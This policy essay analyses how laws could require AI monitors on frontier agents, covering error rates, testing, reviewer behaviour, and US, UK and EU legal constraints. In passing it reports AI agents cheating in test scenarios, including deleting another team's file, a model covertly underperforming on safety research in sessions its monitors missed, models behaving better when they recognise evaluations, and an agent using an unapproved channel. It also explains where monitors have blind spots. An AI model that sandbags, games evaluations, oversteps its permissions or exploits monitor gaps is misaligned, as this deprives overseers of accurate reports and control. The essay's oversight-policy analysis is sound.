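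Both people and models worked under tight limits. Each researcher had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, which comes to ten minutes per proposal. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models did very little written reasoning and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, though a reviewer might also spend about ten minutes on an alert.

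These results don't show that AI monitors are bad, since predicting which research idea an expert will like is a different task from noticing that an agent has copied a password. The reviewers' rate of agreement is more relevant, because if competent reviewers agree on only 77% of the clearest cases, nobody can use their labels to prove that a tool is right 99% of the time. Reviewers may disagree nearly as often about some monitoring questions, such as whether an agent went beyond the spirit of its instructions.

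Models have done much better at a research task in which they could measure their progress. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts at designing experiments for eight AI research problems. The best model, Opus 5.5, outperformed the best human attempts by the equivalent of having 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

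In that study, the AI could try an experiment, see the result and try again. A monitor that misses a harmful session gets no such feedback. The study's findings suggest that AI could help with the experiments needed to build better monitors, but they are not evidence about how often a finished monitor is wrong.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, is easier to mistake for a certificate. One of its benchmarks runs agents through 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The figures for individual models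 are rough. Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

The tracker measures how agents behave, not how accurate monitors are, but its scores are useful to a regulator because they show how much the share of harmful cases can vary between models. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. At the cheating rates above, 97% of its alerts would be right for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only about 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a law set a minimum for the share of alerts that are right, the developer with the best-behaved model would find it hardest to comply. A legal standard should instead limit the two error rates, which don't automatically change with the number of harmful cases.

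A low rate of cheating doesn't make a monitor unnecessary either. As TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports, Gray Swan thinks the rate to aim for is very close to zero, because agents get such opportunities many times a day. At 0.8%, an agent with 1,000 opportunities would cheat about eight times. (Ordinary work may offer fewer temptations than scenarios written to test for cheating, so the real figure could be lower.)

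Monitors already in use miss things. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-6 Astra was underperforming on safety research, mostly in sessions the company's monitors had not flagged, according to an OpenAI post that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

### Why a monitor may do worse in use than in a test

Adding another monitor helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful sessions would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 10% if they missed the same sessions. Related models may well share blind spots, since they learned from much of the same data by similar methods. The risk is probably greatest when a developer uses one model both as the agent and as its monitor.

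Some indirect evidence suggests that models share weaknesses. In a benchmark by Baig and colleagues, reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. But those models were not acting as monitors, and a shared tendency is weaker evidence than shared mistakes. A regulator could measure the overlap directly by giving both monitors the same 300 harmful sessions. If each missed 30 and their mistakes were unrelated, about three sessions would be missed by both. If both missed the same 25, the developer should look for a different second monitor.

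Test results also depend on the agents that supply the misbehaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use, so the test produces fewer harmful sessions for the monitor to find, and those may look different from real ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

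A tester can avoid part of the problem by replaying recordings of real incidents, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face break-in, because the agent's behaviour in them is already fixed. But serious incidents are rare, and developers may have used the recordings to improve their monitors. A regulator would need a supply of cases that developers hadn't seen.

A regulator could ask an AI to write the test cases, but they may be faulty. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 machine-written tasks, some meant to let an agent cheat successfully and others meant not to. When people checked the tasks, 88% of the first kind reliably worked as intended, but only 64% of the second kind did. Suppose a regulator tested monitors on sessions labelled harmful, 12% of which were actually harmless. A perfect monitor would ignore those sessions and appear to miss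 12% of the harm. A test set with that many errors can't verify a 1% limit, so people would have to check the cases first.

People who review the tool's alerts also make errors. A reviewer who sees more than 100 false alerts for every real one is likely to expect the next alert to be false too. If reviewers dismiss a third of the real alerts, the monitor in the example still catches nine out of ten harmful sessions, but the developer acts on only six. The effective false negative rate is then 40%, compared with 10% for the tool alone.

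People may also defer to a tool too readily. Half the flags in the model-screening example were wrong, so an official who treated each one as proof would impose duties on about as many uncovered companies as covered ones. With a monitor, people may be tempted to assume that any unflagged session is harmless. That assumption is safe for a session picked at random, because only about one unflagged session in a million is harmful, but it is risky for a session that already looks odd to an engineer. In May 2026, people at OpenAI noticed an agent using an unapproved channel, and a rule that let staff dismiss anything the monitor hadn't flagged would discourage reports like that.

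Developers can test their reviewers by adding known harmful cases to the queue of alerts and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. A law that set an accuracy standard could require such tests, and the standard would then cover the combined performance of the software and the reviewers.

### Britain's accuracy standard for required technology

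The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 already links a required tool to an accuracy standard, though for illegal content on online platforms rather than for AI agents. Under section 121, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order a platform to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse material in public posts or private messages, or terrorist content in public posts. For child sexual abuse material, it can instead order the platform to make its best efforts to develop or obtain suitable technology. An order can last up to three years. An order to use a specified technology is at the top of the scale from encouragement to a required product, though it applies to one service at a time.

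The act doesn't specify an error rate. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, accredits a technology if it meets minimum standards of accuracy, which the Secretary of State approves and publishes after taking Ofcom's advice. The standards, including any error rate, can therefore be changed without a new act.

That choice also made the standard a limit on Ofcom's power. Without published standards, no technology can be accredited, so Ofcom can't order a platform to use any. Critics feared that the government would use the act to make encrypted messaging services scan everybody's private messages. In September 2023 a minister, Lord Parkinson, assured the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue an order only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy in detecting only child abuse material.

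Setting the standards has been slow. Ofcom opened a consultation on them in December 2024, about 14 months after the act became law, and closed it in March 2025. Ofcom proposed an audit of the evidence behind each technology and asked whether to add independent performance tests. An audit can establish that a supplier tested its product competently, but finding out which of two products misses less requires a common test.

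Ofcom must also consider how an order would affect privacy and free expression, and whether something less intrusive would work. These considerations matter because illegal content is rare, so even a scanner with a low error rate can flag many innocent messages. If a platform carried a billion private messages a day and a scanner wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, a million innocent messages would come under suspicion daily. A false alarm about an AI agent usually just wastes time, so a monitoring law could accept a higher false positive rate, at least for internal agents whose sessions contain little personal information.

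An AI law could follow the British approach, in which the legislature requires a standard and a technical body writes it. But if a monitoring duty couldn't begin until a regulator had accredited a product, it might start years late, and the agents would have changed by then. It would be better to first require developers to run some monitor and report its measured error rates, then add minimum accuracy requirements once there is a credible test.

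### Limits, human comparisons and retesting

The National Institute of Standards and Technology is the obvious body to design such a test in the United States. It is a federal agency that writes technical standards but doesn't regulate AI companies. In January 2026 it published draft voluntary guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Such guidance can make two developers' figures comparable, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. A legislature or regulator should set that limit, because it is a judgement about acceptable risk.

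Good practice matters because a model's score can change even when the model does not. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its blog post gave the model a hallucination rate (how often it states false things as fact) of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found that the figure had fallen to 2% about two hours after the company publicised the post. The figure for the previous model also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. The corrections may well have been right, but under a hypothetical 3% limit they would have changed the model's result from a fail to a pass on the same day.

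NIST also warns that AI models can cheat on evaluations by exploiting loopholes in the tasks. If a monitor's legal status depended on one test, its developer would have a reason to train it on similar cases, and a good score might then show only that the monitor had learned the test.

With a fixed error limit, a developer knows in advance what its tool has to achieve, but proving that the tool meets the limit takes more work than legislators may expect. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of harmful sessions, a tester needs to run it on about 300 harmful sessions without a miss, because a monitor that missed exactly 1% would still catch all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If the monitor misses one, the tester needs about 475 sessions in total. Showing with the same confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless sessions without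 a false alarm.

A monitor's false negative rate can't be measured in ordinary operation because the harmful sessions it misses are too rare to find. In the earlier example, the monitor misses one session a day out of a million. Even if people read 10,000 of the unflagged sessions, they would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The rate has to be measured on staged or recorded cases, and it applies to the real world only as far as those cases resemble real misconduct. A statutory limit of 1% would therefore look more exact than it was. It could also keep a monitor that misses 10% of harmful sessions out of use when the practical alternative is no review at all.

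Comparing the tool with human reviewers avoids that mistake. The monitor passes if it finds at least as much harm as people would, a standard that is easy to justify to the public. But the law has to specify what resources the reviewers get. An expert who spends a day on one session may find more than any monitor, but no company can assign an expert to each of a million sessions. The sensible test gives both sides the same budget. When sessions are numerous and harm is rare, even a mediocre monitor would pass that test easily, so the comparison would put little pressure on developers to improve. It works best for deciding whether to require monitors at all, or whether a company may replace a human check with software.

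Human performance is also an unstable benchmark. Baig and colleagues raised agreement among their researchers by 15 percentage points through discussion and by keeping only confident judgements. A developer could make its tool look better without changing it by comparing it with tired reviewers working alone. Someone other than the developer should choose the reviewers, who should at least get to discuss hard cases.

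Under either kind of standard, monitors need regular retesting, because a test result applies only to one monitor watching one model at one time. Marino and Lane similarly note that compliance software can give the wrong result if its information about a system is even slightly out of date. Sherburn estimates that the best models' advantage in designing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by the models' final scores in the same study, the advantage doubled only about every 15 months. An annual test, like the one European trading firms carry out on their surveillance systems, would probably be too infrequent. It would be better to retest after any major change to the monitor or the model it watches.

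Frequent testing needn't be very expensive. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* discusses a statistical method, long used for school exams, that identifies which questions reveal most about a candidate. One team it cites used the method to cut six AI benchmarks from 28,632 questions to less than 3% of that number. A regulator could use a similarly short test to spot a monitor that had become noticeably worse. To confirm a very low error rate, it would still need hundreds of harmful cases.

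Those cases would have to stay secret, and the tester would have to replace them as developers learned what they were. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason, and Sherburn hasn't released the tasks in his benchmark. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to challenge a bad result, so an independent expert should be able to inspect the cases in a dispute. A company could do the testing, but a public body should choose the cases and set the pass mark, because the company may also have AI developers as customers. According to Faisal, Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

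## What legislatures and regulators have the power to require

Congress could require frontier developers to run AI monitors, provided the law limited how officials could access the records. A federal agency that imposed the same duty under a general statute would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because judges would ask whether Congress had given it that power. A US state can probably impose the duty today, though Congress is considering bills that would limit its power to do so. The European Union's legislature also has the power, but the rights of the people whose conversations a monitor would read limit what the law can require.

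Congress's constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce easily covers AI services sold across the country. Legislatures have so far held back more for political reasons than legal ones. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, this was one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it.

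### A monitoring rule from the Commerce Department

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about a monitoring requirement. Federal officials had ordered Atlantic herring boats to carry observers and pay for them, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute allowed the officials to require observers but did not specify who had to pay in that fishery. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, and sent the case back without settling who should pay.

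Congress can still leave choices to an agency, for instance by letting it require whatever is "appropriate". Judges then decide how far the power extends and whether the agency used it reasonably. Under the major questions doctrine, they are stricter when an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authorisation from Congress before it could use the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

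If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced in the House, the Commerce Department's legal position would depend on how much it tried to do with its power to set "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks".

| Hypothetical minimum requirement | The department's legal position |
|---|---|
| The framework must state whether an AI monitor watches internal agents, what share of sessions it covers and how soon a person sees an alert | Strong, because the bill already requires information on how developers identify incidents |
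| The framework must provide for an AI monitor on every internal agent session | Uncertain |
| The framework must provide for a monitor from the department's approved list | Weak, because the bill creates licences for outside assessors but no approval process for products |

The department would have a decent argument that it could require a monitor. The bill already lists nine subjects that a framework must cover, so a power only to list subjects would add almost nothing. The bill also defines a framework as a set of "technical and organizational protocols", and running a monitor is a technical protocol.

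Developers would reply that the bill asks only for information on how each company identifies incidents, which leaves the method to the company. They would also argue that Congress knew how to authorise orders about safeguards, because it did so in the bill's emergency power, which is subject to hearings and a renewable 90-day limit. Both readings are reasonable. Before 2024, a reasonable reading would probably have been enough for the department to win, but now a judge would have to decide which reading is better.

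A narrow rule is less vulnerable to challenge under the major questions doctrine. Requiring a few wealthy companies to monitor their own AI agents is a much smaller intervention than reorganising the electricity industry. A rule requiring software to read every conversation the public has with an AI model would look much more like a decision Congress should make itself.

The department would also have to be careful how it justified a monitoring rule. Under the bill's exclusivity clause, only the emergency power can be used against an "imminent" catastrophic risk, so if officials warned that disaster was close, developers could argue that the department had used the wrong power. In June 2026, CSIS reports, the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The clause is meant to prevent officials from using other powers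 in this way on grounds of imminent catastrophe.

Even with authority, the department would have to weigh the cost. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the statute let the EPA regulate toxic emissions from power plants if this was "appropriate and necessary", and the EPA treated cost as irrelevant to that decision. It later estimated that the regulation would cost $9.6 billion a year and that reducing the toxic emissions would bring $4 million to $6 million a year in measurable benefits, though it counted far larger benefits from the accompanying fall in other pollutants. The Supreme Court held that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate, but did not have to put a dollar value on every advantage and drawback.

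Under similar wording in the FRONTIER Act, the department must update its minimum requirements as it finds "necessary or appropriate". If the department wants a monitoring rule, it should therefore estimate how much developers would spend on computing power and on staff to check false alerts, and how much the rule would delay their work.

### How truckers defeated one monitoring rule and lost to the next

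The lawsuits over electronic logs in trucks are the best American example of judges reviewing a requirement to use a monitoring tool. In 1995 Congress told regulators to consider "automated and tamperproof recording devices" as part of their work on driver fatigue. The requirement to install such devices took effect in December 2017.

The regulator at first declined to require recorders. In 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down its wider rules on driving hours for ignoring drivers' health, and criticised the agency for not even testing the recorders already on sale. In 2010 the agency issued a rule for companies with poor compliance histories. If inspectors found a violation rate above 10% in a single compliance review, the company would have to put recorders in all its trucks for two years. Such companies had a crash rate 40% higher than the industry's.

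Three drivers and a trade association, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, sued before the rule had forced anyone to install a recorder. The agency argued that they had sued too early. The judges disagreed because the rule was meant to change drivers' behaviour immediately. They added that a driver who had never broken the limits could be made to use a recorder because 11 of 100 colleagues had broken them. AI developers could likewise expect to be able to challenge a monitoring rule as soon as it was final.

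The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for the drivers in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (7th Cir. 2011). The statute required any rule on monitoring devices to "ensure that the devices are not used to harass vehicle operators". Drivers had told the agency that companies used live data to push them to keep driving when tired. The agency answered with one sentence, saying it had taken its statutory duties into account. In court it cited its study of privacy, but the judges replied that privacy and harassment are different. Its lawyer also told them that the devices would be used only to monitor productivity, although the agency had written in the rule that they were for safety and not productivity.

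The court threw out the whole rule on that ground alone, without deciding whether the benefits justified the cost or whether the recorders violated the Constitution. The U.S. Department of Transportation then formally withdrew it.

The next year, Congress ordered the department to require electronic logging devices in most commercial trucks and to address issues including harassment, privacy and data confidentiality. This time the agency held public listening sessions and surveyed drivers and companies. Drivers feared that employers would use the devices to wake them, so the 2015 rule required a mute function or a volume control. The rule also banned harassment through the devices, set up a complaints process, and required each device to keep the original record after any edit.

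The association and two drivers sued again with five arguments, and in the Seventh Circuit's *Owner-Operator Independent Dri v. TRAN* (2016) the judges rejected all of them:

- The drivers argued that the statute called for devices that record "automatically", so a driver should not have to enter anything by hand. The judges replied that only constant video or body sensors could do that, and that Congress had not asked for anything so "breathtakingly invasive".
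- They argued that the definition of harassment was too narrow. The court found it reasonable, and the drivers' one example of a gap turned out to be covered.
- They attacked the forecast of crashes avoided. The court held that the agency needed no cost-benefit analysis because Congress had ordered the devices, and that the savings in paperwork alone exceeded the cost anyway.
- They argued that the rule did too little to keep the data confidential. The court was satisfied, partly because drivers and their employers would hold the data and the agency would not.
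- They argued that the devices amounted to an unconstitutional search. The court disagreed, for reasons that depend heavily on the history of trucking.

On June 12, 2017, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, which made the ruling final (Holland & Knight, 2017).

The agency lost in 2011 because it had skipped something Congress told it to address, not because it lacked authority. A Commerce Department rule that covered only eight of the FRONTIER Act's nine subjects could be struck down for the same reason. The agency's 2016 victory is also a less reliable model than it used to be, because the judges upheld the definition of harassment under *Chevron*, asking only whether it was reasonable. The Supreme Court left earlier rulings of that kind in place in *Loper Bright*, but an agency defining a word in a new AI statute could not count on the same deference.

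### Government access to the records, and compelled reports

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In the 2016 trucking case, the Seventh Circuit reasoned that any search occurs when an official reads the log, not when the device records and stores the data. By that reasoning, a law requiring a developer to run a monitor and keep its alerts would raise little Fourth Amendment difficulty until officials asked to see the alerts.

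Truck inspectors may read logs without a warrant because trucking is a "pervasively regulated" industry, where companies can expect less privacy. Judges decide whether an industry qualifies by looking at how long and how thoroughly the government has regulated it, and at how dangerous it is. Federal limits on truckers' hours date from 1935. The Supreme Court itself has recognised only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. AI development could well count as dangerous, but California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the other frontier AI laws are newer still, so a court would probably treat developers as ordinary businesses for now.

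For an ordinary business, the leading case is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to record details about their guests and show the register to any police officer on demand, and made refusal a crime. The Supreme Court struck down the duty to hand over the register because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before complying, but it left the recordkeeping duty in place. An administrative subpoena that the hotel could contest would have been enough.

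The FRONTIER Act could have a legal problem here. It gives officials access "upon request" to the report of a developer's yearly compliance audit, and violating that section carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General has to go to court to collect, but penalties could build up while the developer was still arguing that the request was improper. The bill provides an expedited hearing for developers that receive a provisional emergency order, and a similar hearing for disputed document requests would remove most of the risk.

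The First Amendment limits what the government can require a developer to publish. California had required large social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express a view on controversial subjects in categories the state had chosen. The judges suggested that California could have required less, for example by asking companies whether they moderated a category without making them define it.

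Requiring developers to run a monitor doesn't compel them to speak. Requiring them to report the share of sessions it covers, or how many minutes pass before a person reads an alert, is also fairly safe from a compelled-speech challenge, because these are facts about a company's operations. The risk grows if a law makes developers publish their opinion on which of a model's political answers count as manipulative. A developer might even object to having to define what counts as "deception" by its AI agents, though the objection would be weaker because that subject is much less political than hate speech.

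### A state acting alone

No federal statute now prevents a state from requiring frontier developers to run monitors. Federal law can override state law (preemption) if Congress says so or if the two conflict. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The president then issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides statutes like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that they conflict with a federal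 regulatory scheme.

Because an executive order can't repeal a state law and a policy statement doesn't bind a judge, the task force has to persuade a court that a particular state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. There is little federal law on monitoring AI agents for a state to contradict. But pressure can weaken or stop state legislation without a ruling. Colorado replaced its act with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original. In Utah, a frontier AI bill passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

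Congress, unlike the president, could block state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have imposed a three-year ban, renewable by Congress, on state laws about how companies build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought the sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. The ban would almost certainly have covered a state requirement to monitor models during development.

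The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower, though it has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of catastrophic risk disclosure, outside assessment, and incident reporting. Running a monitor inside the company falls in none of these areas. Read literally, the clause would let California require a monitor but stop it from requiring the developer to report the alerts to the state or have an outsider check the monitor. The state would then struggle to find out whether developers complied. Developers would also argue that requiring a monitor conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole, and the bill's sponsors may not have intended the gap.

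Representative Trahan's November 19 revision would turn the clause into "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws survive. The Democrats' election victory has improved the revision's prospects. Judges would sometimes find it hard to tell whether a state law is more protective, for example if federal law required a monitor to act within a minute on the riskiest sessions and the state required a next-day review of every session.

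At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued for a single national approach and warned that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers has a point about products that every state regulates differently, but his warning about small businesses hardly applies to a duty that covers only the largest developers.

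Even if Congress does nothing, the Constitution limits state laws that burden interstate commerce. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudguards on trucks, because Arkansas required straight ones and a truck could not legally cross both states without changing its equipment. More recently, the Court has been more reluctant to strike down such laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

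A state law requiring some kind of AI monitor would probably be safe under *Ross*, because a developer could satisfy several states with one good monitor. If California and New York each required a different product, and the two could not run on the same session, developers would have a legal challenge much like the one in the mudguard case.

### Compulsory filtering in EU law

EU judges ask whether a measure is proportionate, meaning it serves a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary and strikes a fair balance between the rights it affects. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, personal data and free expression, so both developers and their users could object to a required monitor.

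The EU's Court of Justice rejected one compulsory tool in *Scarlet Extended v SABAM* (2011). SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for musicians and other artists, wanted an internet provider to install a system that would search all its customers' traffic for pirated files, indefinitely and at the provider's expense. The Court held that EU law ruled out such an order because it would require general monitoring of customers, which an EU directive forbade, and because the system's cost and complexity would burden the provider too heavily. The filter might also have blocked lawful files by mistake.

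Eleven years later, in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court upheld a copyright law that made large sharing platforms liable for pirated uploads unless they made their best efforts to keep out works that the owners had identified. The law didn't specify a tool, but the Court found that platforms receiving huge numbers of uploads had no practical alternative to automatic filters. It therefore reviewed the law as a restriction on free expression. A legislature can't avoid this kind of review by requiring only an outcome if AI developers need a monitor to achieve it.

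The Court upheld the law because it contained several safeguards. The law barred platforms from blocking lawful uploads, and the Court held that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with free expression. Users kept the right to quote and parody. Platforms had to look only for works whose owners had supplied the necessary information, and did not have to independently judge everything that people posted. Users could complain if a platform blocked their uploads, and a person had to review the decision.

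The duty to look only for identified works would be hard to copy in a rule on AI monitors, because a monitor has to recognise misconduct that nobody has described in advance. This matters most when the monitor reads the public's conversations. A law that made developers search everyone's chats for signs of danger, indefinitely and at their own expense, would resemble the order in *Scarlet*, although it isn't settled whether the EU's ban on general monitoring protects chatbots. An internal coding agent is an easier case because monitoring it doesn't stop members of the public from speaking, and a person can check an alert before acting on it.

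Requirements to keep logs also raise privacy problems. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may process personal data because a law requires it, but that law has to be proportionate. The company must collect no more data than it needs and delete the data when it no longer needs them for that purpose. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everybody's communications for six months to two years. Those records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they had said. An order to keep complete AI conversations for as long would be more intrusive. Internal logs can also contain personal data, so they need a deletion date too.

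### Features that make a requirement more likely to survive

In the United States, Congress should write the duty to run a monitor into the statute, as it did with truck logs in 2012. An agency can then set technical details such as response times, but it should respond in writing to every factor Congress lists and estimate the cost. The developer should keep the records. Officials should be able to demand specific records, with a prompt hearing before any penalty starts, and should use them only to enforce the safety law. Truck regulators accepted a similar limit on how police could use the logs, which helped persuade judges to uphold the log requirement in 2016.

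A state should define the monitor by what it has to detect, and accept any product that can detect it. It should also put the duty to run the monitor in a separate section from any duty to report or undergo an audit. If Congress later overrides the reporting duties, the state can argue that the rest of its law still stands.

An EU law would be safest if it covered only developers' internal agents. If legislators wanted to include public conversations, they would need to limit what the monitor searches for and how long the developer keeps the results, and let users have a person review any decision against them. Limiting the duty to internal agents would also help an American law, since the rule would look less like a major question and most private conversations would stay out of the government's reach. But this limit would leave out misconduct by agents working for customers, which a legislature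 would have to address separately.

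## Cost ceilings and duties that begin when compliance becomes cheap

A legislature that worries about regulating AI too early can pass a duty now and have it begin only once software has made compliance cheap. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas proposed this mechanism, which they call an automatability trigger, in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* in January 2026. It is a good answer to the fear that a costly rule will burden small developers before anybody knows whether the rule is worth having. But their sample clause caps less of the cost than it seems to, and the harm the rule is meant to prevent could occur before compliance becomes cheap. Adding a date on which the duty begins even if compliance is still expensive would fix much of this.

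California estimated that initial compliance with its consumer privacy law would cost businesses about $55 billion. Legislators sometimes impose an expensive rule and hope that its cost will fall, which can work. The cost of complying with the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limits on carbon emissions from power plants, was well below the first estimates, largely because renewable energy kept getting cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier think it is risky to base AI law on that hope alone, so under their trigger the duty would begin only after the cost of compliance falls.

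The trigger is also a political bargain. *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a follow-up essay in Lawfare, describes a trade in which people who want regulation agree to wait, and people who oppose it commit to accepting it once AI has advanced. Few supporters of regulation would trust a promise to act later, so the commitment goes into the statute. Laws that take effect only when some condition is met already exist and are called sunrise clauses. In the podcast *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Frazier gives the example of states that allow no new occupational licence until a study has found a need for one.

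### Which compliance work gets cheaper

The proposal depends on a forecast that AI agents will do more and more of the computer work that regulations require, which O'Keefe and Frazier call automated compliance. They expect agents to take over paperwork, automated evaluations, and other technical safety work. Agents could attack a model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming) and help protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. AI can also supply some of the feedback that people used to give during training, and explain in ordinary language what is happening inside another model. Some frontier developers already automate part of their red-teaming.

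Other compliance work will stay expensive. An AI agent can't guard the door of a data centre. If a law requires human testers to try to break a model's safeguards, the developer has to pay them. If a rule makes developers hold back a new model's weights for six months, software can't shorten the wait.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, is more optimistic. In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), he predicts that compliance costs will fall so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. His prediction covers only the office work of complying, not the changes a law forces on a company's products or conduct. He also accepts that AI can't fully automate compliance with rules that require people to deal with one another, such as review by a board or consultation with the public. O'Keefe and Frazier expect these remaining costs to be larger than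 Ohm does. They add that even if he is right about eventual costs, legislators still have to decide what to do in the meantime.

A monitoring duty would include both kinds of work. Software reads the sessions, and that will probably get cheaper. If the law also requires a person to check each alert, the reviewers' wages and the cost of agents waiting for a decision will not fall with it. The developer with a million sessions a day in the earlier example would need 21 full-time reviewers even if its monitor were free. It could cut that number only with a monitor that raised fewer false alarms.

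### The model clause, part by part

O'Keefe and Frazier attach their sample trigger to a hypothetical bill about biological weapons. The bill would fine anyone who exported a model's weights without authorisation if the model cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and could greatly help an amateur engineer a pathogen. Help meets this standard if it raises the amateur's chance of success by 50% or halves the cost, compared with using only the internet. Developers now rely heavily on human experts to measure such help, and small companies, unlike large ones, may be unable to afford them.

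The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined, "in their reasonable discretion", that a suitable automated system existed. The system would only have to identify whether the bill covered a given model. The developer of a covered model would still need authorisation to export it, and the clause does not limit the cost of getting that authorisation.

A rule could cap the system's false positive and false negative rates at 1% each, though this would still allow many wrong flags if covered models are rare. Checking the false negative limit would be difficult because officials would need a few hundred models that they already knew could help amateurs make pathogens, and that many may not exist.

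The testing system would have to be available to every firm subject to the bill for at most $10,000 per model evaluation, on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms", a phrase familiar from patent licensing. The access condition guards against a large developer building the only good test and keeping it from rivals. The wording is slightly circular, because a firm would learn whether it was subject to the bill by running the test. A better draft would open the test to any firm that might be covered.

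The last condition is a summary of the analysis that a person can easily interpret and review. The clause doesn't specify who that person is or what happens if they disagree with the result.

All the figures are placeholders. O'Keefe and Frazier put the month's notice, the error rates and the price in square brackets, which drafters use for terms a legislature can change, and they don't derive the $10,000 from evidence. O'Keefe told Rozenshtein that Congress should not rush to copy the language into a bill. The trigger determines when a duty begins, but O'Keefe and Frazier leave open whether developers would have to use the tool once it existed. A legislature would have to choose between requiring it and letting firms keep their human experts.

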